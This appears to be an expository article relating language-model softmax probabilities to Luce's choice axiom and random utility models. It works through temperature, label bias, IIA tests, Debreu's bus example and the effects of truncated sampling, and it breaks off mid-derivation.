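# Softmax Outputs as Luce Choice and Random Utility Models

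## Choice probabilities, menus and what a language model outputs

A language model is a program that writes text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and the software draws the next token at random according to these probabilities. Economists and psychologists have long used the same function to describe people who usually, but not always, choose the option they value most.

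If a shopper chose A over B on 70% of her visits, an economist would infer that she values A more than B, and could estimate by how much. A language model that has to answer A or B might give A a probability of 70% and B 30%. The same formula describes both cases, so the model's probabilities could be interpreted in the same way, but that inference is open to doubt. The 70% might reflect something like a preference, or it might only be the number the sampling software uses to pick a token.

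When a question has a correct answer, the probability of A might also be a forecast of how likely A is to be right. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, found that models trained only to predict text are well calibrated, meaning that when such a model puts 70% on its leading answer, that answer is right about 70% of the time. Further training by reinforcement learning to follow instructions broke this calibration. Tests of preference therefore need questions without a correct answer. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, used investment portfolios, where more return comes with more risk and the right balance depends on what the investor wants.

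### From scores to probabilities

Machine-learning researchers call the raw score of a token its logit. (The "logit model" of economics is a different thing, so "logit score" is the safer term.) If the scores are s₁ to sₙ, the softmax gives token i the probability

p(i) = exp(sᵢ/T) / [exp(s₁/T) + … + exp(sₙ/T)]

where T, the temperature, is a positive number that the user or the provider sets. Take three tokens with scores 2, 1 and 0, and T = 1. The exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which add up to 11.107, so the probabilities are about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

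Adding 100 to every score multiplies each exponential by the same factor, which cancels between numerator and denominator, so the probabilities don't change. Only differences between logit scores therefore matter. The difference between two scores, divided by T, is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. This quantity is called the log-odds and is measured in nats. A split of 70 to 30 corresponds to 0.85 nats.

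A temperature below 1 widens these differences, and one above 1 narrows them. At T = 0.5 the same three scores give 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016; at T = 2 they give 0.506, 0.307 and 0.186. Scores that produce a 70–30 split between A and B at T = 1 produce 84–16 at T = 0.5 and 60–40 at T = 2. A stays more likely than B at every temperature, but the 70% figure depends on the temperature as well as the scores. When T is near zero, the model picks the highest-scoring token almost every time, and when T is very high, every token in the vocabulary becomes about equally likely.

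### Why theories of choice need probabilities

People do not always choose the same option from the same menu, which is the set of options available to them on one occasion. In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky showed subjects ten pairs of monetary gambles twenty times each, and many subjects gave different answers to the same pair. The simplest theory of choice does not allow for this, because it assigns one option to each menu.

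Lapses of memory or attention don't fully explain such reversals. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, had people choose between lotteries and paid them for one round picked at random. When repeats of a question were far apart and unannounced, 90% of the subjects changed at least some answers. When the experimenters told subjects beforehand that they would ask a question three times in a row, 71% still did. Almost all the changes were on questions where neither lottery was clearly better, and 29% of the subjects paid a small fee at least once to choose by coin flip.

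Theorists therefore replaced the single choice with a choice probability, the probability that an option is chosen from a given menu. This probability depends on both the option and the menu. Im (2024), in slides on Tomasz Strzalecki's *Stochastic Choice Theory*, gives an invented example with three options and every menu of two or more.

| Menu | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| x, y | 0.3 | 0.7 | – |
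| x, z | 0.1 | – | 0.9 |
| y, z | – | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| x, y, z | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The definition requires only that each row add up to 1. In this table, z is chosen over x by nine to one when they are the only options, but the two are equally likely when y is also available. Adding z to the menu of x and y changes the odds of x against y from 3:7 to 1:8, which violates Luce's choice axiom. It also raises the probability of y from 0.7 to 0.8, which no random utility model allows if its noise doesn't depend on the menu. Theories of stochastic choice constrain how the rows relate to each other, so a language model's 70–30 split, which is a single row, cannot refute any of them.

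Im also distinguishes two interpretations of such a table. The numbers may be how often one person makes each choice, or the share of a population that makes it, where members have different but fixed preferences. The distinction is less clear for a language model because it has learned from text by many people. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, point out that a model could learn either kind of number from its training data, such as the market shares of two brands or the strength of one buyer's taste.

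### Three candidates for the menu

A shopper's menu is what is on the shelf, but at least three things could count as the menu for a language model, and a result about one of them may not hold for another.

The softmax's literal menu at each position is the model's whole vocabulary, which contains tens of thousands of tokens or more and is the same at every step. On this menu, the odds between two tokens depend only on their two scores. If the software removes some tokens and rescales the rest, the ratios among the remaining tokens stay the same as a matter of arithmetic, so no experiment could show otherwise. The vocabulary is also a wider menu than experimenters usually have in mind. Buchanan and Foster told models to reply with A or B only, and most complied almost perfectly, but Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, put about a quarter of its probability on other tokens.

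**The options in the prompt.** To test whether a third portfolio changes the choice between two others, an experimenter has to add it to the prompt. The model then computes all its scores again from the new text, and the softmax does not guarantee that the gap between the first two scores stays the same. Rankings can also be inconsistent across prompts. The scores within one prompt are numbers, so they cannot form a cycle, but three separate prompts with one pair each can produce A over B, B over C and C over A. This is why Buchanan and Foster describe their axioms as "not mechanical consequences of the architecture". Nearly all the experiments on language models concern menus written into the prompt.

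A prompt of this sort also separates three things that are easy to confuse. The option is the portfolio, say a 5% expected return with a standard deviation of 10%. Its label is the letter A. The token is the unit of text that expresses the label, and there may be several, since some vocabularies hold one token for "A" and another for "A" with a space before it. Buchanan and Foster add up the probabilities of these variants so that all of them count toward the same label. The effect of the label itself is harder to deal with. To isolate it, they offered each model the same portfolio twice, once as A and once as B, so any departure from an even split has to come from the letter or its place in the list. The smaller Llama 3.1 model came closest to even, with an average score equivalent to a split of about 58 to 42. Several others, among them Qwen 3 14B and Gemma 4, put nearly all the probability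 on one label.

Their remedy is to ask every question twice, with the labels swapped the second time, and take half the difference between the two gaps in log-odds. Suppose portfolio X, labelled A, leads Y by 1.5 nats. After the swap, Y is labelled A and leads X by 0.5 nats. The raw probabilities of X are 82% and 38%, so the two presentations favour different portfolios. Half the difference between the gaps is 0.5 nats in favour of X, which gives X a probability of 62%. The remaining 1.0 nat of X's original lead comes from the label A. The correction is exact only if the label adds the same amount in both presentations.

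Outside multiple-choice tests, a model replies in sentences, and the same answer can be worded in many ways. The probability of a wording is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. The probability of the answer is the sum of the probabilities of all wordings with that meaning. For the capital of France, Nakkiran and colleagues would add the probabilities of "Paris", "It's Paris", "The capital of France is Paris" and every other string that means the same.

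Ranking answers without summing the probabilities of phrases that mean the same thing can reverse their order. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, showed that "computer" and "PC" split the probability of a single idea, so a good answer with many names can lose to a worse one with few. In a medical example from Dixon (2026), *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, one prompt yields 0.45 for "urgent review" and 0.15 for "immediate escalation", while a rewording with the same information yields 0.20 and 0.40. The more probable phrase changes, but the probability of urgent action is 0.60 both times. The softmax doesn't determine which phrases belong together, so someone has to decide. Nakkiran and colleagues used a second language model to reduce each reply to a short standard answer. On this reading, whoever sorts the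 replies partly determines the menu.

### Reading the probabilities or counting the answers

If a model's weights are public, a researcher can find its choice probabilities by running the prompt once and reading off the score of every token. With a closed model, the usual method is to ask the same question many times and count the answers. Counting gives a noisy estimate. If the true probability is 70%, the standard error is 4.6 percentage points with a hundred answers and 1.4 with a thousand.

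A researcher can read a language model's choice probabilities exactly, but has to read them at the right position in the output. Many studies use the first token of the reply. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared first-token probabilities with the text that followed on multiple-choice questions, and found that they heavily misrepresent the eventual answer in models tuned to follow instructions. Such a model may well begin with a few words of preamble or a refusal rather than the answer.

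Sun and Zhang look instead at the first token that settles the choice, which they call the pivot token. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to choose Pampers diapers, Huggies or neither, at sixteen prices and a thousand times per price. Typical replies began "I would choose" or "Based on the information provided", so the pivot came at the sixth token on average, though its position varied widely. In each run they recorded both the brand chosen and the probabilities at the pivot. The two measures agree on average because, given the words so far, the chance of picking a brand is its probability at the pivot (rescaled so that the options add up to 1), and averaging over all possible openings gives the overall chance. Estimating price sensitivity to within 10%, with 95% confidence, took 5 runs per price using the probabilities and 93 using the brands chosen.

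The proof assumes a temperature of 1 and no filter that cuts off unlikely tokens. At other temperatures, the early words appear in the wrong proportions, and both measures can shift. Asking the model to state its probabilities doesn't work as a shortcut either. When Sun and Zhang tried this, the stated probabilities implied a markedly different demand curve from the model's choices.

When a model reasons before it answers, the pivot probability from a single run can be far from the model's overall choice probability. In the diaper study, the variance of the choices averaged 0.1109 and the variance of the pivot probabilities 0.0046, so the words before the pivot accounted for only about 4% of the randomness and the draw at the pivot for the rest. A page of reasoning can reverse those shares. If the reasoning ends by recommending B, the pivot probability of B will be close to 1, while another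 run with different reasoning may put A close to 1. A single run then shows near-certainty even if the model picks A 70% of the time across runs. Averaging the pivot probabilities over many runs still gives the right figure, but it takes almost as much compute as counting the choices.

Experimenters can often measure choice probabilities only by counting a model's final answers. According to a forum thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, developers who request token probabilities from OpenAI's recent models are told that these "are not supported with reasoning models". OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also takes no temperature setting while its reasoning is on, according to the documentation of LiteLLM, a tool for sending requests to many companies' models. Counting final answers still measures a choice probability in the economist's sense, but it does not show how much of the variation arose in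 the reasoning and how much in the last draw, and the experimenter has to accept the provider's temperature.

### Representation and mechanism

Buchanan and Foster prove that softmax sampling is equivalent to adding independent random noise from a particular distribution to each token's score, then taking the token with the highest total. Economists would recognize the second procedure as maximizing a utility that has a random part. Both procedures give the same probabilities, including the 70–30 split, so nobody could tell from the output which one was used. Ordinary sampling software can compute the probabilities and draw from them directly, without adding noise to the scores.

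The theorem supplies a representation, a mathematical description that reproduces behaviour as if it came from a utility function. It does not identify the mechanism, the process that produces the behaviour. Research on people faces the same gap, but there the mechanism is hidden. A person who takes A 70% of the time may have shifting tastes, may have fixed tastes and make mistakes, or may be mixing on purpose. To tell these apart, Agranov and Ortoleva used questions asked in a row and assumed that tastes and information stay fixed for three consecutive questions. They concluded that most of their subjects were mixing on purpose, but they grant that without this assumption their data would not rule out shifting tastes.

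An economist has to infer a person's utility but can read a language model's logit scores directly, which Buchanan and Foster consider an advantage. Sun and Zhang also compare token probabilities with utility, but they call the analogy "methodological rather than ontological" and take no position on whether models have beliefs. Their caution seems right, because the theorem applies to every token of every text. After "The capital of France is", the model gives "Paris" a high score, and the same proof turns that score into a utility for Paris, though nobody would say that the model wants Paris to be the capital. Interpreting the 70% as a sign of utility requires evidence that the same values for A and B also account for the choices when the menu, the labels and the wording change, and the theorem cannot provide that evidence.

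## Luce's choice axiom and the content of a softmax formula

In *Individual Choice Behavior* (1959), the psychologist R. Duncan Luce stated a condition under which one fixed set of values accounts for a person's choices from every menu. Write p(a, A) for the probability that she picks option a from menu A, and let B be a smaller menu that contains a and some of the other options in A. Luce's choice axiom is

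p(a, A) = p(a, B) × p(B, A)

where p(B, A) is the probability that her pick from A is one of the options in B. Suppose a restaurant serves steak, lamb and several fish dishes, and a diner orders meat 40% of the time. If she would order steak on half her visits when the restaurant had only steak and lamb, the axiom implies that she orders steak from the full menu 20% of the time.

An equivalent form is easier to work with. Apply the axiom to a and then to b, with B = {a, b} both times, and divide one equation by the other. The term p(B, A) cancels, which leaves

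p(a, A) / p(b, A) = p(a, b) / p(b, a)

The ratio between two options is therefore the same on every menu that contains both, a property called the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2020) prove the equivalence in full in *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality*. They call the ratio condition "odds independence" because economists also use "IIA" for a condition of Kenneth Arrow's for non-random choice.

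### From constant ratios to utilities

Luce also assumed positivity, which means that the chooser sometimes picks each of the two options in any pair. With that, constant ratios are enough to give every option a number. Take any option r as a reference and let the weight of x be its odds against r:

v(x) = p(x, r) / p(r, x)

The weight of r itself is 1. Now put x, y and r on one menu. By IIA, x is v(x) times as likely as r on this menu, and y is v(y) times as likely as r, so x and y stand in the ratio v(x) to v(y). IIA carries that ratio over to every other menu containing x and y. Since the probabilities on a menu add up to 1, only one formula is left:

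p(x, A) = v(x) / (the sum of v(y) over every y in A)

Changing the reference option multiplies all the weights by the same number, which cancels in the formula, so choices determine the weights only up to a common multiple. If u(x) is the natural logarithm of v(x), the formula becomes a softmax at temperature 1, with utilities in place of logits. Multiplying all the weights by a constant adds a constant to every utility, so choices determine the utilities only up to an added constant.

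Suppose someone picks a over b three times out of four, and b over c two times out of three. The odds are 3:1 and 2:1, so if c has weight 1, b has weight 2 and a has weight 6. Luce's model then predicts her choices from two menus not yet offered. She will pick a over c with probability 6/7, and from all three options she will pick in the ratio 6:2:1, or about 67%, 22% and 11%. The choice axiom in its original form gives the same probability for a, because the probability of picking a from the pair {a, b} times the probability of picking either a or b from all three is 3/4 × 8/9 = 2/3. The log-weights of a and b differ by 1.10 nats and those of b and c by 0.69, which add up to the difference of 1.79 between a and c.

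Because the gaps have to add up, pairs alone can refute the model. Multiply the odds of x against y, of y against z and of z against x, and the weights cancel to give 1. Rearranged, this is the product rule:

p(x,y) p(y,z) p(z,x) = p(y,x) p(z,y) p(x,z)

If the chooser faces each pair once, Luce's axiom requires the cycle "x over y, y over z, z over x" to be as likely as the opposite cycle. In the example, both have probability 1/14. If she picked a over c with probability 4/5 instead of 6/7, the two probabilities would be 0.100 and 0.067. She would still favour a over b, b over c and a over c, which is a consistent ranking, but no set of Luce weights would fit her choices. The two probabilities also differ in Im's invented table of x, y and z, where they are 0.189 and 0.021.

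### Utility and temperature share one scale

A softmax with temperature T depends on the utility u and the temperature only through the ratio u/T. Utilities of 1.79, 0.69 and 0 at temperature 1 give the same probabilities on every menu as utilities of 3.58, 1.39 and 0 at temperature 2. An experimenter who observes choices at a single temperature therefore cannot distinguish strong preferences with a lot of noise from weak preferences with little noise, however many menus they try.

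This limits comparisons between choosers. If one language model splits 70–30 between two portfolios and another splits 90–10, the gaps are 0.85 and 2.20 nats. The second model may have a larger difference in utility, or it may have the same difference and less noise. Comparisons within one chooser are safer, because the temperature cancels from the ratio of two gaps. In the example with a, b and c, the first gap is 1.58 times the second at any temperature.

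A researcher who varies a language model's temperature can recover the ratio of two settings, because halving the temperature doubles every gap between log probabilities as long as the logits stay the same. The scale of the utilities remains unknown, because she could call the two settings 2 and 1 instead of 1 and 0.5, double all the utilities, and fit the data equally well. The logits have a definite unit only because the software treats T = 1 as the setting that leaves them unchanged.

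### A single menu tests nothing

Any set of positive probabilities that add up to 1 is the softmax of its own logarithms, because the exponential of ln pᵢ is pᵢ and dividing by their sum changes nothing. If a town has cloud on 50% of days, rain on 30% and sun on 20%, scores of −0.69, −1.20 and −1.61 reproduce these figures. An economist could call the scores utilities, even though nobody chooses the weather.

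The softmax at the end of a language model is therefore not evidence for Luce's model. If an engineer replaced it with another function that produces positive probabilities, each output would still be the softmax of some set of scores. Luce's claim is that the weight v(x) of an option x is the same in every menu A that contains it.

We can see how much this claim rules out by counting free probabilities. Three options form three pairs, and each pair has one free probability because its two probabilities sum to 1. The menu of all three options adds two more, for a total of five. Luce's model has only two parameters, because multiplying all three weights by the same number doesn't change the probabilities. The model therefore imposes three restrictions. One is the product rule for the pairs, and the other two fix the ratios on the three-option menu. In general, n options have (n − 2) × 2ⁿ⁻¹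 + 1 free probabilities across all menus, and the model has n − 1 parameters.

| Options | Menus of two or more | Free numbers | Luce parameters | Restrictions | Restrictions on pairs alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 11 | 17 | 3 | 14 | 3 |
| 5 | 26 | 49 | 4 | 45 | 6 |
| 10 | 1,013 | 4,097 | 9 | 4,088 | 36 |

A prompt with ten options, by contrast, gives nine free probabilities to fit with nine parameters, so the fit is perfect for any model.

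Researchers can add restrictions by specifying how utilities depend on the options' attributes. The lecture slides *Random Utility Models 2* write the utility of an option as a weighted sum of its attributes. For portfolios, the attributes might be return and risk, so the model would have only two weights, however many portfolios there were. A single menu of ten portfolios would then test the model, because the two weights would have to fit nine independent choice probabilities. But a failure could mean either that the weights change with the menu or that the attributes are the wrong ones.

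Testing constant ratios by counting answers also takes a lot of data, as Luce warned in 1959. With a hundred answers to the three-way menu above, b would come up about 22 times and c about 11 times. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of b to c would run from about 1 to about 4, so the experimenter could hardly tell a true ratio of 2 from an even split. Reading a language model's probabilities directly removes this sampling error. But the ratios are very unlikely to match to many decimal places, so nearly every model will violate IIA by some amount. The informative result is therefore the size of the violation in nats.

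### Masking an option or rewriting the prompt

Testing IIA requires rewriting the prompt, because masking a token (forbidding the software to select it) and rescaling the rest keeps the remaining ratios by arithmetic. Suppose a prompt lists the menu A = {a, b, c}, each option with a single-token label, and the model gives them probabilities 6/9, 2/9 and 1/9. If the experimenter masks the token for c, a and b get 3/4 and 1/4. The probability of a on the smaller menu B = {a, b} is p(a, A) / p(B, A) by construction. This is Luce's axiom rearranged and also the ordinary definition of a conditional probability, so even an untrained model with random scores would pass a test based on masking.

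When a new prompt lists only a and b, IIA becomes the empirical claim that the gap between their scores is still 1.10 nats. If the new scores are 4.0 for a and 4.6 for b, the model now favours b and violates IIA, although it computed both sets of probabilities with the same softmax.

The same distinction applies to people. A researcher could look through a diner's past orders, ignore the days when she had fish, and compute how often she chose steak over lamb on the remaining days. Or the researcher could ask the restaurant to stop serving fish and record what she orders. Frequencies computed the first way satisfy the axiom automatically, but those observed after fish is removed from the menu may not.

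Masking is this harmless only when each answer is one token. Suppose a model asked to name a city gives "New York" probability 0.3, "New Delhi" 0.3 and "Paris" 0.4, and "New" is a token of its own. The software removes New Delhi by masking "Delhi" after "New". The model still begins with "New" 60% of the time but now always continues with "York", so New York rises to 0.6, Paris stays at 0.4, and their ratio changes from 3:4 to 3:2. Rescaling the probabilities of whole answers would have kept the ratio at 3:4. A tester who masks token by token could therefore report a failure of IIA caused entirely by the software.

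A real change in the menu can also be a good reason to choose differently, because menus carry information. The economist Amartya Sen described a guest who won't take the last apple from a basket but will take one if another remains, since that still leaves an apple for someone else. Adding a third portfolio to a prompt might likewise hint at what the person asking has in mind, so a violation of IIA doesn't always indicate confusion.

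### Debreu's objection

The economist Gérard Debreu gave the best-known argument against the axiom in 1960. The usual version, which the article *Debreu's choice model* restates, involves a car and two buses that differ only in colour. When a commuter can choose only between the car and the red bus, she takes each half the time. The bus company then adds a blue bus that runs on the same route at the same times. She doesn't care about colour, so she would split her trips evenly between the two buses if they were her only options, and likewise between the blue bus and the car.

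All the pairwise odds are even, so the three Luce weights are equal and the model predicts one third for each option. It would be more sensible for her to keep taking the car half the time and divide her bus trips between the two colours, which gives 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The odds of the car against the red bus then rise from 1:1 to 2:1, and IIA fails. Under Luce's model, a company that ran ten buses in ten colours would cut the car's share to 1/11 without improving the service.

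Pairwise tests would miss this failure, because every pairwise choice probability is 1/2 and the product rule holds. The ratio of red to blue on the three-way menu also matches Luce's model. Of the three restrictions, only the one on the ratio of car to bus fails. Luce weights could therefore fit a language model's pairwise choices perfectly and still give the wrong shares when a prompt lists two near-identical options.

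The objection also applies when each commuter always makes the same choice between car and bus. Half of a town's residents might always drive, while the other half always take a bus and don't mind which. The shares would then be 1/2 for the car and 1/4 for each bus. Rodríguez, who uses a train instead of a car in his lecture notes, concludes that how reasonable the axiom is depends very much on the nature of the choices.

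### Redefining or grouping the options

One reply to Debreu is that if the options are "car" and "bus", adding a second bus, painted blue, doesn't change the menu, so the axiom doesn't apply. This works well for exact clones, but researchers have to decide what counts as the same option before they see the data. If they merge options every time IIA fails, the axiom can't be refuted. Many options are also similar without being the same, such as an express bus and a local one, and merging them would discard a real choice.

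**Nested logit** keeps the options separate and puts similar ones in a group, or nest. The chooser first picks a nest and then an option within it. If the options in a nest have weights v₁ to vₙ, the weight of the whole nest is

(v₁^(1/λ) + … + vₙ^(1/λ))^λ

where λ is a number between 0 and 1. With λ = 1, the weights simply add up, which is Luce's model. For two buses of weight 1 each, the nest has a weight of 2^λ, and the car's share is 1/(1 + 2^λ). This is 33% at λ = 1 and 41% at λ = 0.5, and it approaches 50% as λ approaches zero, so the model also covers the express bus and the local one. IIA still holds inside each nest. The researcher usually has to draw up the nests in advance, and the wrong nests give the wrong predictions.

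The New York example has a similar structure because two answers share a first token. Removing one shifts its probability to the other and leaves the group's total probability unchanged, as would happen with the two buses if λ were near zero.

Wise and Hausman (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, called the independence property "quite unrealistic in many choice situations". Their alternative allows the random parts of the utilities to be correlated, so whatever makes a commuter favour the red bus one morning can also make her favour the blue one.

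Psychologists tried to explain similarity by looking at what options have in common. The lecture slides *Heuristic Choice Models* describe a 1962 model by Frank Restle in which each option is a set of valued features, or aspects. To decide between two options, the chooser picks an aspect. If only one option has it, the chooser takes that option, and otherwise picks another aspect. Shared aspects therefore have no effect. With more than two options, the chooser compares one pair, then compares the winner with the next option. This procedure brings back the bus problem, because the car wins one third of the time if the chooser picks the first pair at random and every contest is even.

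Amos Tversky's elimination by aspects (1972) avoids this by comparing all the options at once. The chooser draws an aspect that some of the remaining options have and others lack, with probability proportional to its weight. She drops every option without it and repeats until one option is left. The encyclopedia entry *Elimination by aspects* gives the example of a traveller who rules out hotels with fewer than three stars, then narrows the list by walking distance from the beach and by guest reviews. The traveller starts with the most important aspect, but in Tversky's model the order is random.

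For the commuter, let "car" have a weight of 1, "bus" a weight of 0.9, and "red" and "blue" 0.1 each. Between the car and the red bus, the weights are 1 against 0.9 + 0.1, so the split is even. On the full menu, the four weights add up to 2.1, so she draws "car" with probability 1/2.1, or 48%. If she draws "bus", she eliminates the car and is equally likely to choose either bus. If she draws "red" or "blue", she chooses that bus immediately. Each bus therefore has a share of 26%. As the colour weights approach 0 and the weight of "bus" approaches 1, the shares approach 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

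If no two options share an aspect, a single draw settles the choice, and the model reduces to Luce's, with each option's weight equal to the sum of the weights of its aspects. Kohli and Jedidi (2015) show that multinomial logit, the economists' name for the same formula, is a special case of elimination by aspects. IIA is therefore most plausible for options that have little in common, and an experimenter can make it fail by adding a clone of an existing option.

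### Options with zero probability

A softmax gives every option a nonzero probability, but real data contain options that nobody ever picks. Horan's *Extended Luce Rules* gives examples from consumer purchases to international trade. A count of zero is by itself weak evidence that an option's probability is zero, because an answer that never appears in a thousand replies could still have a probability as high as about 0.3%.

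Language models can give tokens a probability of exactly zero, because the software often drops unlikely tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Min-p sampling keeps every token whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the top token's.

Zeros cause trouble for Luce's model. Echenique and Saito (2017), in *General Luce Model*, describe Alice, who usually takes wine over beer but sometimes takes beer. Between beer and soda she sometimes takes soda, but she never takes soda when she could have wine. In Luce's model, this last fact would give soda a weight of zero, and she could never choose it from any menu. Their general Luce model adds a function c that selects some of the options on each menu A. Every option has a positive weight, and the probability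 of x is

p(x, A) = v(x) / (the sum of v(y) over every y in c(A))

if x is in c(A), and zero otherwise.

In the threshold version of the model, an option is never chosen if the best option on the menu has more than 1 + α times its weight, with α ≥ 0. Min-p sampling is the same rule with its fraction set to 1/(1 + α). Suppose wine, beer and soda have weights 6, 2 and 1 in every prompt, with practically no probability on other tokens. The table compares a plain softmax with min-p sampling at a fraction of 1/4 (α = 3) and with top-k sampling at k = 2.

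| Menu | Plain softmax | Min-p, 1/4 | Top-k, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| wine, beer | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.75, 0.25 |
| beer, soda | 0.67, 0.33 | 0.67, 0.33 | 0.67, 0.33 |
| wine, soda | 0.86, 0.14 | 1, 0 | 0.86, 0.14 |
| wine, beer, soda | 0.67, 0.22, 0.11 | 0.75, 0.25, 0 | 0.75, 0.25, 0 |

Min-p sampling reproduces Alice's behaviour but violates IIA, since the ratio of beer to soda is 2:1 without wine and infinite with it, even though their weights stay the same. Truncation can also violate regularity, the condition that adding an option never makes an existing one more likely. If beer has weight 2 and ten brands of soda have weight 1 each, beer is chosen with probability 2/12, or 17%. Adding wine, with weight 6, causes all ten sodas to be removed, and beer rises to 2/8, or 25%. An experimenter who counts a truncated model's answers could wrongly attribute to the model's scores a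 violation that the sampling settings caused. Turning truncation off or reading the scores directly avoids this error.

Top-k sampling fits the general Luce model but not the threshold version, because with k = 2 it keeps soda when the only other option is wine or beer, but removes soda when both are on the menu. Top-p sampling doesn't fit the threshold version either. With p = 0.8, it removes soda from a menu of wine and soda, because wine has 86% of the probability. On a menu of wine and ten sodas, wine has only 38%, so top-p keeps most of the sodas.

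Echenique and Saito replace IIA with a weaker axiom, Cyclical Independence, which compares ratios only where both options have positive probability. Choices often still determine the ratio of two options' weights, even if the options never both have positive probability on the same menu. Suppose this is true of wine and soda under min-p sampling. If wine is three times as likely as beer on one menu, and beer is twice as likely as soda on another, then wine has six times the weight of soda. Without an option like beer to link the two, choices would not determine the ratio.

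Because the general model allows any function c, it fits every chooser who always gives the same answer to the same menu. It even fits someone who always takes x over y, y over z and z over x, whatever weights the researcher assigns. A language model that puts nearly all its probability on one answer per prompt almost always gives the same answer, and if truncation removes the other answers, its output contains no information about the weights.

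Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues do the opposite, keeping Luce's choice axiom but dropping positivity, which they consider too restrictive because it can force a chooser to sometimes pick an option that is plainly worse than another. They prove that the axiom then describes a two-step process in which the chooser keeps only the options that tie for best under one fixed ranking, then divides the probability among them by Luce's formula. Alice's choices don't fit this process, because she sometimes picks each drink when offered wine and beer, and each when offered beer and soda, so all three would have to tie, yet she never picks soda over wine. A model that always outputs its top token fits, provided its ranking stays the same across prompts.

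They present the theorem as support for Luce's 1977 description of his axiom as "a canon of probabilistic rationality", because the first step is the standard definition of rational choice without randomness. When every option has a positive probability, however, all the options tie and the first step removes nothing. The axiom then requires only the constant ratios in the second step, which Debreu's commuter has good reason to violate.

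## Random utility: where the noise comes from

Debreu's commuter violates Luce's axiom, but she could still be taking the option she likes best every morning if her tastes change from day to day. Suppose she prefers driving to any bus on half of all mornings and any bus to driving on the other half, and is equally likely to prefer the red bus or the blue bus on any given day. She then drives half the time whether the town runs one bus or two, and when there are two, she takes each a quarter of the time.

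Random utility models generalize this account. On each occasion the chooser draws a utility function U at random and takes the option with the highest utility:

p(x, A) = the probability that U(x) ≥ U(y) for every y in A

The distribution of U must be the same for every menu. If each menu could have its own distribution, the model would fit any table of choice probabilities. The utilities of different options may be correlated, as they are for the commuter's two buses. Ties must have probability zero.

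When a chooser maximizes U, the choice depends only on the order in which U ranks the options. Every random utility model is therefore equivalent to a mixture of rankings, as Saito (2019) proves in *Lecture Note on the Theory of Random Utility Models*. In this mixture, the chooser draws one complete ranking and takes the highest-ranked option on the menu. Three options can be ranked in six ways, four in 24, and ten in about 3.6 million.

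### From Thurstone to McFadden

Random utility began in the study of perception. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed that the same tone produces a slightly different sensation each time someone hears it, and that a person comparing two tones picks the one that produces the stronger sensation at that moment. In the simplest version, his Case V, each option has a fixed value plus normally distributed noise, with the same variance for every option. *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (Yellott, 1977) quotes Thurstone's suggestion that researchers also try triangular and other distributions.

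Luce's axiom constrains choice probabilities and assumes nothing about sensations, but Luce found that his model and Case V make almost the same predictions for pairs. In the earlier example, someone picks a over b three times out of four, and b over c two times out of three. Luce's model predicts that she picks a over c 85.7% of the time, and Case V predicts 86.5%. The difference is smaller than the standard error of a percentage estimated from a thousand answers.

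Block and Marschak (1959), in *Random Orderings and Stochastic Theories of Response*, dropped the assumption of normal noise and asked which choice probabilities a distribution over rankings can produce. The economist Daniel McFadden then made random utility a standard statistical tool. In his 1974 conditional logit model, an option's utility is a weighted sum of its measured attributes plus noise from a Gumbel distribution. The researcher estimates the weights from people's choices.

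### How Gumbel noise produces the softmax

In an independent-noise model, option i has a fixed utility uᵢ and the chooser takes the option with the highest total uᵢ + Xᵢ. The noise terms Xᵢ are independent and have the same distribution. Eric Holman and A. A. J. Marley showed in the 1960s that this procedure gives the softmax if the distribution is Gumbel, which means that

P(X ≤ x) = exp(−e⁻ˣ)

The Gumbel distribution has a single peak, a longer right tail, a mean of about 0.58, and a standard deviation of about 1.28. The derivation is easiest if we treat the choice as a race.

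If a random waiting time Y exceeds t with probability e⁻ᵗ, then X = −ln Y has a Gumbel distribution, because X is at most x exactly when Y is at least e⁻ˣ, which has probability exp(−e⁻ˣ).

Let vᵢ = exp(uᵢ). The total for option i is then ln vᵢ − ln Yᵢ = −ln(Yᵢ/vᵢ), so the option with the highest total has the shortest time Yᵢ/vᵢ. This time exceeds t with probability exp(−vᵢt) and has density vᵢ exp(−vᵢt) at t.

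Option i wins at time t if its own time is t and all the other times are longer. The noise terms are independent, so these probabilities multiply. Let V be the sum of all the weights on the menu. The product of the exponentials is exp(−Vt), and adding up over all possible times gives

P(i wins) = ∫₀^∞ vᵢ exp(−Vt) dt = vᵢ/V = exp(uᵢ) / (the sum of exp(uⱼ) over the menu)

This is the softmax at temperature 1. Multiplying the noise by T gives the softmax at temperature T, because dividing every total by T leaves the order unchanged and turns each utility uᵢ into uᵢ/T.

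We can picture weights of 6, 2 and 1 as three alarm clocks that ring at random, on average six times, twice and once an hour. The clock with weight 6 rings first with probability 6/9. Removing the third clock doesn't affect the other two, so their odds of ringing first stay at 3:1, as IIA requires.

The race also explains the bus problem. In Luce's model, a blue bus is an extra clock with its own noise, so adding it doubles the rate at which bus clocks ring. Equivalently, if two equally good buses have independent Gumbel noise, the utility of the better one is on average ln 2, or 0.69 nats, higher than that of a single bus. The commuter's two buses share most of their noise, so the second adds almost nothing. Luce's prediction of one third for the car therefore depends on independent noise, and a commuter who maximizes utility every day needn't choose the car a third of the time.

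### When only Gumbel noise will do

Luce's model follows from independent Gumbel noise, but other noise might conceivably give it too. Yellott proved that it can't, under these conditions:

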